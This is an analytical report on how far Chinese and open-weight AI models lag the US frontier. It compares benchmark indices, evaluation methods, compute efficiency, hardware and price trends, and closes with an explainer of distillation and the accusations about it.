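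Such moves spread know-how mostly within each country. Nearly 70 people left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. In the United States, OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic's were to join OpenAI, according to figures from early 2026 that 钟 cites. Far fewer people take know-how from one country to the other. Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers went to China in six years, and most of the ten became professors or joined companies other than the leading model developers.

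Published research crosses borders more easily, but it now flows mainly from China to the United States. American labs can read DeepSeek's technical reports, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose even the parameter count or training data size for several of their leading models. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four.

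Secrecy of this kind should slow the spread of new methods. Mertens and colleagues measured shared progress up to mid-2024 but none in the following nine months. This is consistent with the field sharing less, but the estimate is too noisy to establish that. Among the major developers alone, shared progress over the whole period had only about the same effect as doubling compute, and even that could be due to chance. Secrecy can't protect everything a lab knows, because competitors can study a model's answers and train their own models on them.

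## How far behind the United States are China's best models?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), China's best model was about five months behind the American frontier in July 2026. Other estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and some reports express the gap as a percentage and describe it as nearly closed. The American lead in points has grown since the summer, but there is weaker evidence that the lag in months has also grown.

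Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the best Chinese model at any given time, and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in May 2026 put it about eight months behind. Stanford HAI's AI Index used people's votes on which of two answers they preferred. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on that measure, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

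### Seven months on average

The ECI scores of 1 September 2026 show how long each recent American record stood before a Chinese model matched it:

| American record | Date | ECI | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 8.0 |
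| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September | More than 5.9 |

The seven completed lags average seven months, the same as the longer-run figure. They seem to get shorter towards the bottom of the table, partly because a recent record can have a completed lag only if a Chinese model matched it quickly. The slower cases, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's, are still open.

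Small errors in the scores can also change the measured lag. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 0.6 points below o3, well within the margin of error. If it had scored one point higher, the time Chinese models took to match o3 would have been 7.5 months instead of 9.4.

### How the US government measured eight months

CAISI's method resembles the one behind the ECI, but it works with individual tasks instead of average benchmark scores. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

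p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The ECI's formula also has a slope for each benchmark, which the agency left out because the simpler version predicted results well enough. It then proceeded as follows:

1. It collected results for 35 models on tasks from 16 benchmarks, using the same agent software and the same limits on tokens for every model.
2. It found the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. Five domains counted equally (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), as did the benchmarks within each domain.
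3. It converted the capabilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.
4. It drew one trend line through the best American models over time and another through the best Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines was about eight months.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On the standard Elo scale, a 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. If V4 Pro's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's should be 93%. If V4 Pro's chance is 90%, GPT-5.5's should be 99%, so an easy test would make the two models look almost equal.

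The results on the nine benchmarks used for V4 Pro fit that description:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
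| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 74% |
| Three mathematics competitions (average) | Mathematics | 98% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 led by 33 to 39 percentage points on three benchmarks and by no more than seven on the other six. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are *held-out* tests, meaning their questions aren't public, so developers can't easily train models on them.

None of those three large differences amounts to 14 times the odds. Going from 32% to 71% on the hacking test, for example, raises the odds only about fivefold. The main reason is probably that each benchmark includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can, which shrink the difference between their average scores.

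Estimates of V4 Pro's lag depend on the benchmarks used. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own report used different benchmarks, on which V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those models were about two months old, implying a lag of about two months rather than eight.

CAISI had seen a similar pattern in November 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3% on the academic exam MMLU-Pro, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and did slightly better than GPT-5 on one mathematics competition (93.1% to 91.8%). But it trailed GPT-5 in software engineering (56.2% to 63.0%) and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40.0% to 73.5%). By then, Chinese models had nearly caught up on written exams but were still well behind on some tasks that take many steps.

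### Is the eight-month figure fair?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers American export controls, and a government that wants to stay ahead of China may prefer results that show it is ahead. CAISI developed two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench because it is private. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only a sample of the tasks.

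The equal-weight rule also puts half the total weight on the three tests with the largest American leads. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each among the nine, so each of those benchmarks counts for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counts for a tenth. Someone who mostly wants help with mathematics or science would notice a much smaller difference between the two models.

CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a technical mistake less likely. Weighting the three hardest-to-match tests heavily is also defensible, because a test on which both models score 96% can't show which is better.

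The best reply is that the ECI, which comes from outside the government, also puts V4 Pro close to GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.0, and came out eight and a half months later. The ECI and the government's evaluation use different benchmarks and formulas.

A more serious problem is that V4 Pro wasn't China's best model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it scored 151.0 on the ECI, a level American models had reached five to six months before. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) also ranked Kimi K2.6 above V4 Pro, 54 points to 52. CAISI said only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Eight months is a sound estimate for DeepSeek in spring 2026, but it is probably two or three months too long for China as a whole.

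### What a 2.7% lead means

Stanford's percentage comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo-style scores, from which it is possible to work out how often people should prefer one model to another:

share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, 2.7% more than the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, which had about 1,464. With a 39-point difference, voters should prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

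That lead is small, but 2.7% is a poor measure of it because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would shrink the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but voters would still prefer the American answer 56% of the time. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 would be 3% worse than Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, and V4 Pro would be 37% worse than GPT-5.5 on the government's scale.

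The American lead on Arena was larger in March 2026 than it had been 13 months earlier. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points and trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%, as Caixin Global reports. That is a gap of about six points, which corresponds to the American model winning 51% of the votes.

Arena reflects ordinary use, since many people ask chatbots the kinds of question its visitors ask. But if both models can answer a question well, the votes depend on style and taste, and visitors may miss a subtle mistake in a difficult answer. Two models can therefore be nearly level on Arena even if one is half a year behind at hard tasks. The September ECI scores also leave out ByteDance, so the two rankings don't compare the same Chinese companies.

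Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. If analysts calculate such a figure the same way every month, a fall suggests that China is catching up. But the percentage can't be converted into months or into a difference in what the models can do.

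### Kimi K3 and the claims of parity

China's position improved quickly in the first half of 2026. At the end of April, the best Chinese models scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which topped a global ranking for *agentic coding*, in which a model does programming jobs by itself. It did less well on the ECI, which measures general capability, scoring ten points below Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier, and slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max from May.

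Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, wrote the next day that K3 exceeded or nearly matched the most advanced publicly released American models. K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was first on Arena's ranking for building web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). With that lead, voters should prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. The best American model had led Arena's general ranking by roughly the same margin in March.

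The most careful early analysis was *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). Moonshot had published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, so K3 lost to Fable 5 on most tests even by Moonshot's own figures. The selection was also narrow. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested agentic work or image understanding, none tested very long documents, and none seriously tested advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

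scaling01 then measured K3's lag on two indices by finding the American models just above and just below it and counting the months since their release:

| Index | Lag between releases | Lag between trend lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Both rows measure K3, so the difference comes from the tests. Agentic tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index at the time, and K3 was especially good at those. The ECI covers a wider range and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Its lag is the better guide to general capability, though Artificial Analysis's index may be more useful to a company that wants an everyday coding assistant. scaling01 used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI later published 157.3, which falls between the same two American models,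 so the range is the same.

The two indices had also disagreed in mid-2025. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reported that the American lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months, and ranked DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 as the best Chinese model. On the ECI, the first American model to outscore that version had come out more than five months before it.

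K3's supporters and critics both had to leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since 24 February. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161. Counting it would hardly change K3's lag looking back, because GPT-5.4 Pro publicly passed K3's score only nine days after that date. It makes a large difference to how far K3 was behind the best model in existence. (A joint test of K3 by the British and American governments, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dealt only with hacking.)

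K3 hadn't reached parity, but five months was a short lag by the standards of the previous two years. The real lag may be somewhat longer. scaling01 argues that K3 needs more tokens than American models to solve the same problems, and that American companies' longer safety testing could add a month to the gap.

### Did the gap widen in the autumn?

K3 kept its third place for only a few weeks. By mid-September it was ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A change to the index may also have contributed to the drop. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a private test of long office projects and gave more weight to held-out questions.

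Moonshot closed most of the gap on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the index that day, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests to the index, upgraded three and dropped three. K3.1 Pro fell to 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, so the gap between them grew from three points to 12 although neither model had changed.

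That jump doesn't show whether China fell behind in October, but it does suggest that the old index overrated K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that stayed in the index, K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, at 67%. It did far worse on two of the new or upgraded tests. It scored 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, against 68% for Opus 5.5.

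Moonshot may have trained its models with the older, better-known tests in mind, which would have inflated their scores on the old index. Or the new tests may require abilities that the old index didn't measure and that Chinese models are slower to acquire. Either way, the new figure is more realistic.

The clearest evidence of widening comes from after the revision, when the tests stayed broadly the same:

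| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Early December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4: 47 | 18 |

The best American score rose by seven points in about six weeks, while the best Chinese score hardly changed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still gave a gap of 11 to 12 points on 4 December, which fits the October scores but leaves out Fable 5.2.

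The ECI also suggests that the gap has grown, but it isn't conclusive. In its September data, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model. The American record rose from 162.5 to 174 between June and November. If no Chinese model had improved on K3, the gap would have grown from five points to almost 17. K3.1 Pro is presumably better than K3, so the actual gap should be smaller.

Along with the revised index, Artificial Analysis introduced a "Progress Index" for comparing models over time. EconoTimes reports that, on that scale, K3.1 Pro matched an American model released 93 days earlier, which puts the lag at about three months on 23 October. A three-month lag is consistent with a 12-point gap if the American leaders improved very quickly between July and October, and the ECI suggests that they did.

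By 5 December, the American model that K3.1 Pro had matched was about four and a half months old, so China was about that far behind on this measure if K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 were still its best models. The lag could be longer on the ECI. American models passed K3's score at the beginning of March, so China would be nine months behind if K3 were still its best model, but K3.1 Pro has since come out, so the lag is less than nine months.

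The gap in points has therefore widened, while the lag is probably between four and a half and nine months, a range that includes both July's five months and the long-run average of seven. One or two Chinese releases could reverse the widening. A chip shortage may have delayed such releases, but it would not be unusual for either country to go six weeks without improving on its best model.

### How long until China matches today's leader?

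All the lags given so far measure how long ago American models reached China's present level. Any estimate of how long China will take to match Fable 5.2 is a forecast.

A lag can be measured as the time since the leader had the follower's present score, or as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. The first is the gap in points divided by the leader's rate of improvement, and the second is the gap divided by the follower's rate. If the gap is ten points, and the leader gains 20 points a year while the follower gains ten, the follower is six months behind by the first measure and a year behind by the second. After that year, the leader would be 20 points ahead.

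scaling01 applied this to Mythos Preview in July 2026. The trend line for the best Chinese models reached its estimated score of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave the model to selected users. Allowing for uncertainty in the Chinese trend, the range was roughly nine to 14 months. Moonshot had been improving faster than the national trend, and its own line reached 161 in late December 2026, a forward lag of eight and a half months. Both estimates are well above the five or six months that the same analysis found looking back.

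A similar calculation is possible for Fable 5.2, with its score of 174. The best Chinese ECI score rose from 144.8 in July 2025 to 157.3 in July 2026, or about 13 points a year. Between January and July 2026 alone, the rate was closer to 20 a year. Starting from Kimi K3, China needs almost 17 more points:

| Chinese rate of improvement | Reaches 174 in | Time after Fable 5.2's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
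| 13 points a year | Around November 2027 | About 12 months |
| 20 points a year | Around May 2027 | About 6 months |

These dates depend heavily on past rates continuing. Epoch AI also revises old scores, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's. A three-point change to K3's score would shift the dates by two or three months.

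## How soon do open-weight and smaller models match the frontier?

In 2026 the best open-weight models were about half a year behind the best closed ones, although published estimates range from three to ten months. The best model that fits on one gaming graphics card was about a year behind. Both lags are short because a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. But the leaders benefit from the same improvements, so a follower can quickly match last year's best model without getting closer to this year's.

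### Four months or seven?

Two Epoch AI studies measure the overall lag between open-weight and closed models on the ECI. The first, in October 2025, found an average lag of about three months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and an average gap of 7 points. The second, in May 2026, found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points for the period from 1 January to 28 May.

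The lag varied widely around the first average. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model. The increase from three months to four is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling behind.

At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points should take about seven months, not four. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore "match" an old record while scoring below it.

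Epoch's scores for 28 May 2026, the last day of the study, show how much this matters. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and the leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.35:

- **Converting the gap:** 7.75 points at 14 points a year is 6.6 months.
- **Requiring an equal score:** The record passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. That was 6.3 months earlier.
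- **Counting near-ties:** GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2, only 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6. If that counts as a tie, Kimi K2.6 was level with the frontier until GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February, 3.7 months earlier.

Epoch reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if open models had to outscore the closed model they were catching up to. Frontier performance also improves in jumps, which accounts for small differences between the first two methods.

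Six months is the better figure because, under the near-tie rule, noisier test results would produce more ties and so a shorter lag, even if the models stayed the same. Six months is also close to the seven-month average for China, whose companies made most of the leading open-weight models in 2026.

### Other estimates

Other analysts have used different tests. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) uses 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the testing organisation METR. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only hacking. The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which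 gives the lag of individual models.

| Test | Date | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI, near-ties count | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| ECI, higher score required | January–May 2026 | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 8–10 |
| 18 benchmarks, averaged | June 2026 | Just under 5 |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
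| Kimi K3.1 Pro alone | December 2026 | 3.1 |

The measured lag differs most between public and private tests. The 17-benchmark analysis sets a series of thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The lag on public tests would look shorter if open developers tuned their models to well-known tests or left test questions in their training data.

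The private figure could be too high for other reasons. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath. But ordinary work resembles public benchmarks even less than the private tests do, and closed developers have more paying customers to learn from, so the lag in practical use is probably longer than the four to six months on public tests.

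Analysts disagree even more about the trend. Dborin found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since 2024 and, if the trend continued, would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this projection seriously because the average lag across all 18 benchmarks was flat. The projected date has passed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind the leader on the revised index. The 17-benchmark analysis instead found that the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

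Mozilla is more optimistic. It found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. Closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long, so at those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months. The forecast calls for caution because METR has tested few open models and Mozilla campaigns for them. Mozilla's technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

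Open-weight models can become more economically important even if their lag behind the frontier stays the same. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. R1 and K3 were about equally close to the frontier when they were released, but frontier models had become far more useful by the time of K3.

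### Why a capability gets cheaper

The first developer to reach a new level of capability has to do so with the chips and methods available at the time. Later developers can buy more computing power per dollar and use better algorithms. They also know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how the first developer reached it.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. The computing power of AI chips per dollar was doubling about every two years, which would cut the cost by a factor of four over that period. Better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, which would cut it by a further factor of 40. Together these give a 160-fold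 reduction, close to the actual fall.

The paper calls this combination *compute efficiency* and describes it with two functions. One turns dollars into computing operations, and the other turns operations into performance:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(dollars))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so the richest developers build more capable models.

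An invented example shows how the effects work together. Suppose that efficiency rises tenfold every two years, and that a developer's score is:

score = 10 × log₁₀(spending in $ millions × efficiency)

| Spending on a training run | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| $100 million | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| $10 million | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Through the access effect, the cost of reaching a score of 30 falls from $1 billion at the start to $100 million after two years and $10 million after four. Over the same period, the performance effect raises the richest developer's score from 30 to 50. The second developer stays ten points and two years behind, even though it can soon do everything the leader could do at the start.

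The table holds spending constant, but leaders have been raising theirs. If the leader spends $10 billion in the second year, it scores 50 instead of 40. The $100 million developer reaches 30 that year, two years after the leader did, so its measured lag is still two years. But it won't reach 50 until the sixth year, four years after the leader. The published lag can therefore stay steady while the time needed to match the leader's newest model grows.

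Pilz and colleagues also discuss performance ceilings. Once a task is nearly solved, extra efficiency barely helps the leader, and the others catch up. This has happened on GPQA Diamond, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports scores of 93.5% for K3 and 92.6% for Claude Fable 5. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Followers should therefore soon be good enough at tasks with a ceiling, such as sorting customer complaints, but take longer at open-ended research.

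#### Do shared improvements explain the short lag?

The basic model assumes that every developer gets the same improvements at the same time. If that were true, followers should be further behind than they are. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given exam score about 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 20 months to reach the leader's current score.

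DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of GPT-5 on the ECI eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Both compute estimates are rough, so this one case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that DeepSeek also benefited from better methods of its own or from copying closed models. Shrinking a stronger model can also save a lot of training, as in Nvidia's 50-fold reduction.

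### How soon does it run on one graphics card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, just over seven months on two academic exams and 12.4 months on Arena. Developers may tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use could be longer.

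The card's memory determines which models qualify. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has about 29.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch set aside 6.6 gibibytes for the text the model is working on and 2 for other software, which left about 21 for the weights. If the weights are compressed to about half a byte each, they fit in that space for a model of roughly 40 billion parameters. Long answers lower this limit, because 20,000 tokens of text can take up 15 gibibytes instead of 6.6.

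Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters and should fit on the same card. It scored 145.0 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The frontier had passed that level with o3 in April 2025, so Qwen was 12 months behind. The 90% range on its score is about three points either way, so the lag could be anywhere from eight to 16 months.

By the same method, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was seven and a half months behind in August 2025. The consumer lag may have grown, but few small models have ECI scores, so a better one could be missing from the data. The compressed version that fits on the card may also do slightly worse than the version Epoch scored.

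### How fast do prices fall?

Most people don't run models themselves, so for them a capability spreads when its price falls. According to Epoch AI, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though it fell much faster for some tasks than for others. A tenfold fall over 23 months means the price halved about every seven months.

The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens the model writes as well as the price per token. Epoch AI found that the average answer from a reasoning model was getting five times longer each year. If a newer model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, its answer costs half as much.

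The same problem affects comparisons between open and closed models. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index and had 30% of its list price. But list prices are per token, and by December GLM-5.4 cost about five times as much per task as a higher-scoring OpenAI model. Open weights can still push prices down, because any company with enough chips can offer the same model and compete with its developer.

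### Using, running and training

A capability can spread in three ways, which give people different amounts of control. Someone who *uses* a model through a service needs only an account, but the provider can raise the price, block certain requests or close the account. Someone who *runs* an open-weight model can also modify it and keep their data private. A developer that can *train* such a model can make the next one without waiting for anyone else's release.

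Kimi K3 is much harder to run than to use, because all 2.8 trillion of its parameters have to be in memory. That is 70 times as many as fit on the gaming card. K3 uses only 104 billion of them on each token, but different tokens need different parts of the model. Moonshot publishes the weights at only about half a byte per parameter, but they still take up at least 1.4 terabytes.

According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, K3 barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. At $5 an hour each, 16 chips cost about $700,000 a year, excluding staff.

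A single user can't make that worthwhile. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 newer chips, or about 425,000 tokens an hour. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so that output would cost a little over $6. The owner would need about a dozen constant users to match Moonshot's price, ignoring the separate charge for input. Adding a small model that drafts text for K3 to check raises the speed to 370 tokens a second, but one user would still get only about $20 worth of output an hour.

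A large company or a government could easily afford this, and might choose it for privacy or to avoid being cut off. A school or small business would normally pay a hosting company to run K3, and could switch to another host if the price rose.

Training is even harder. Pretraining a model with 104 billion active parameters on 15.1 trillion tokens, the amount used for K2-Horizon, would take about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, the final run alone would cost about $13 million, and K3 may well have used more data. The published weights also come without instructions for reproducing them. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases disclosed its training data in the detail that the standard definition of open source requires.

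The lag of about six months is therefore how long it takes to get a model that others have trained. It is weak evidence of how soon most countries or companies could train one themselves.

### What could end the short lag?

A few companies could widen the gap between open-weight models and the frontier by keeping their best models closed. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, the next-best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored more than five ECI points lower. Without K3, open-weight models would have been about four and a half months further behind the frontier that day.

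Some developers have become less open. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, but Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service in 2026. Alibaba has released the weights of many models but kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, but it has less reason to once customers will pay for it.

However, Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban on open models but decided against it. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier. Ergo's lag suggests that if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models but American companies kept releasing theirs, the gap would grow by months rather than years.

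Harder benchmarks could also lengthen the measured lag, as the October revision of Artificial Analysis's index widened the gap in points. That would partly correct an earlier underestimate. The real lag would grow only if future progress depended more on things open developers lack, such as compute for very long training runs or feedback from large business customers.

Further growth in open-weight models would mainly limit who can run them. Moonshot's largest open model grew from one trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later. Another 2.8-fold increase would give almost eight trillion parameters, which would take up about four terabytes at half a byte each, far too much for the eight-chip server that barely holds K3. The best open-weight model could then stay six months behind the frontier while fewer people had the hardware to run it.

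## How much of the catching up is distillation?

Distillation means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. It has probably shortened China's lag by some months, but Chinese developers still have to do most of the work of building a model themselves. There is plenty of evidence, though mostly from the American companies concerned, that they have collected a great deal of text from American models. There is much less evidence on how much that text improved their own models.

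### How distillation works

In the original form, which dates from 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, summed over the whole vocabulary:

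loss = −Σ p_teacher(word) × log p_student(word)

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. From one sentence, the student learns both that Canberra is the best answer and that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Paris.

Outsiders can't do this with a closed model because paid services don't reveal enough of the probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The simplest version also requires teacher and student models that divide text into the same tokens. Developers therefore mostly use it within their own model families. It can help during pretraining as well as afterwards. Peng, Lv and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now Z.ai) explored its use in pretraining in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024).

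A paying customer sees only the words the teacher wrote. The student trains on them like any other text, so the loss reduces to −log p_student(the teacher's word). A single answer of "Canberra" doesn't show what probability the teacher gave "Sydney". Over many answers the student still gets a fair estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so the main disadvantage is that it needs more data.

The teacher can supply answers, reasoning and grades. Its answers show the student what a good response contains, but they also pass on habits, which is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. Its reasoning, the steps it writes before answering, is more valuable because it shows how to work through a problem, but American companies usually show only a summary of it. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

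Distillation doesn't replace pretraining or reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to learn from its own attempts at problems. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model can't generate them instead. The developer also has to build the problems, the software in which the student works on them, and reliable ways to check the results.

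### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its response. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

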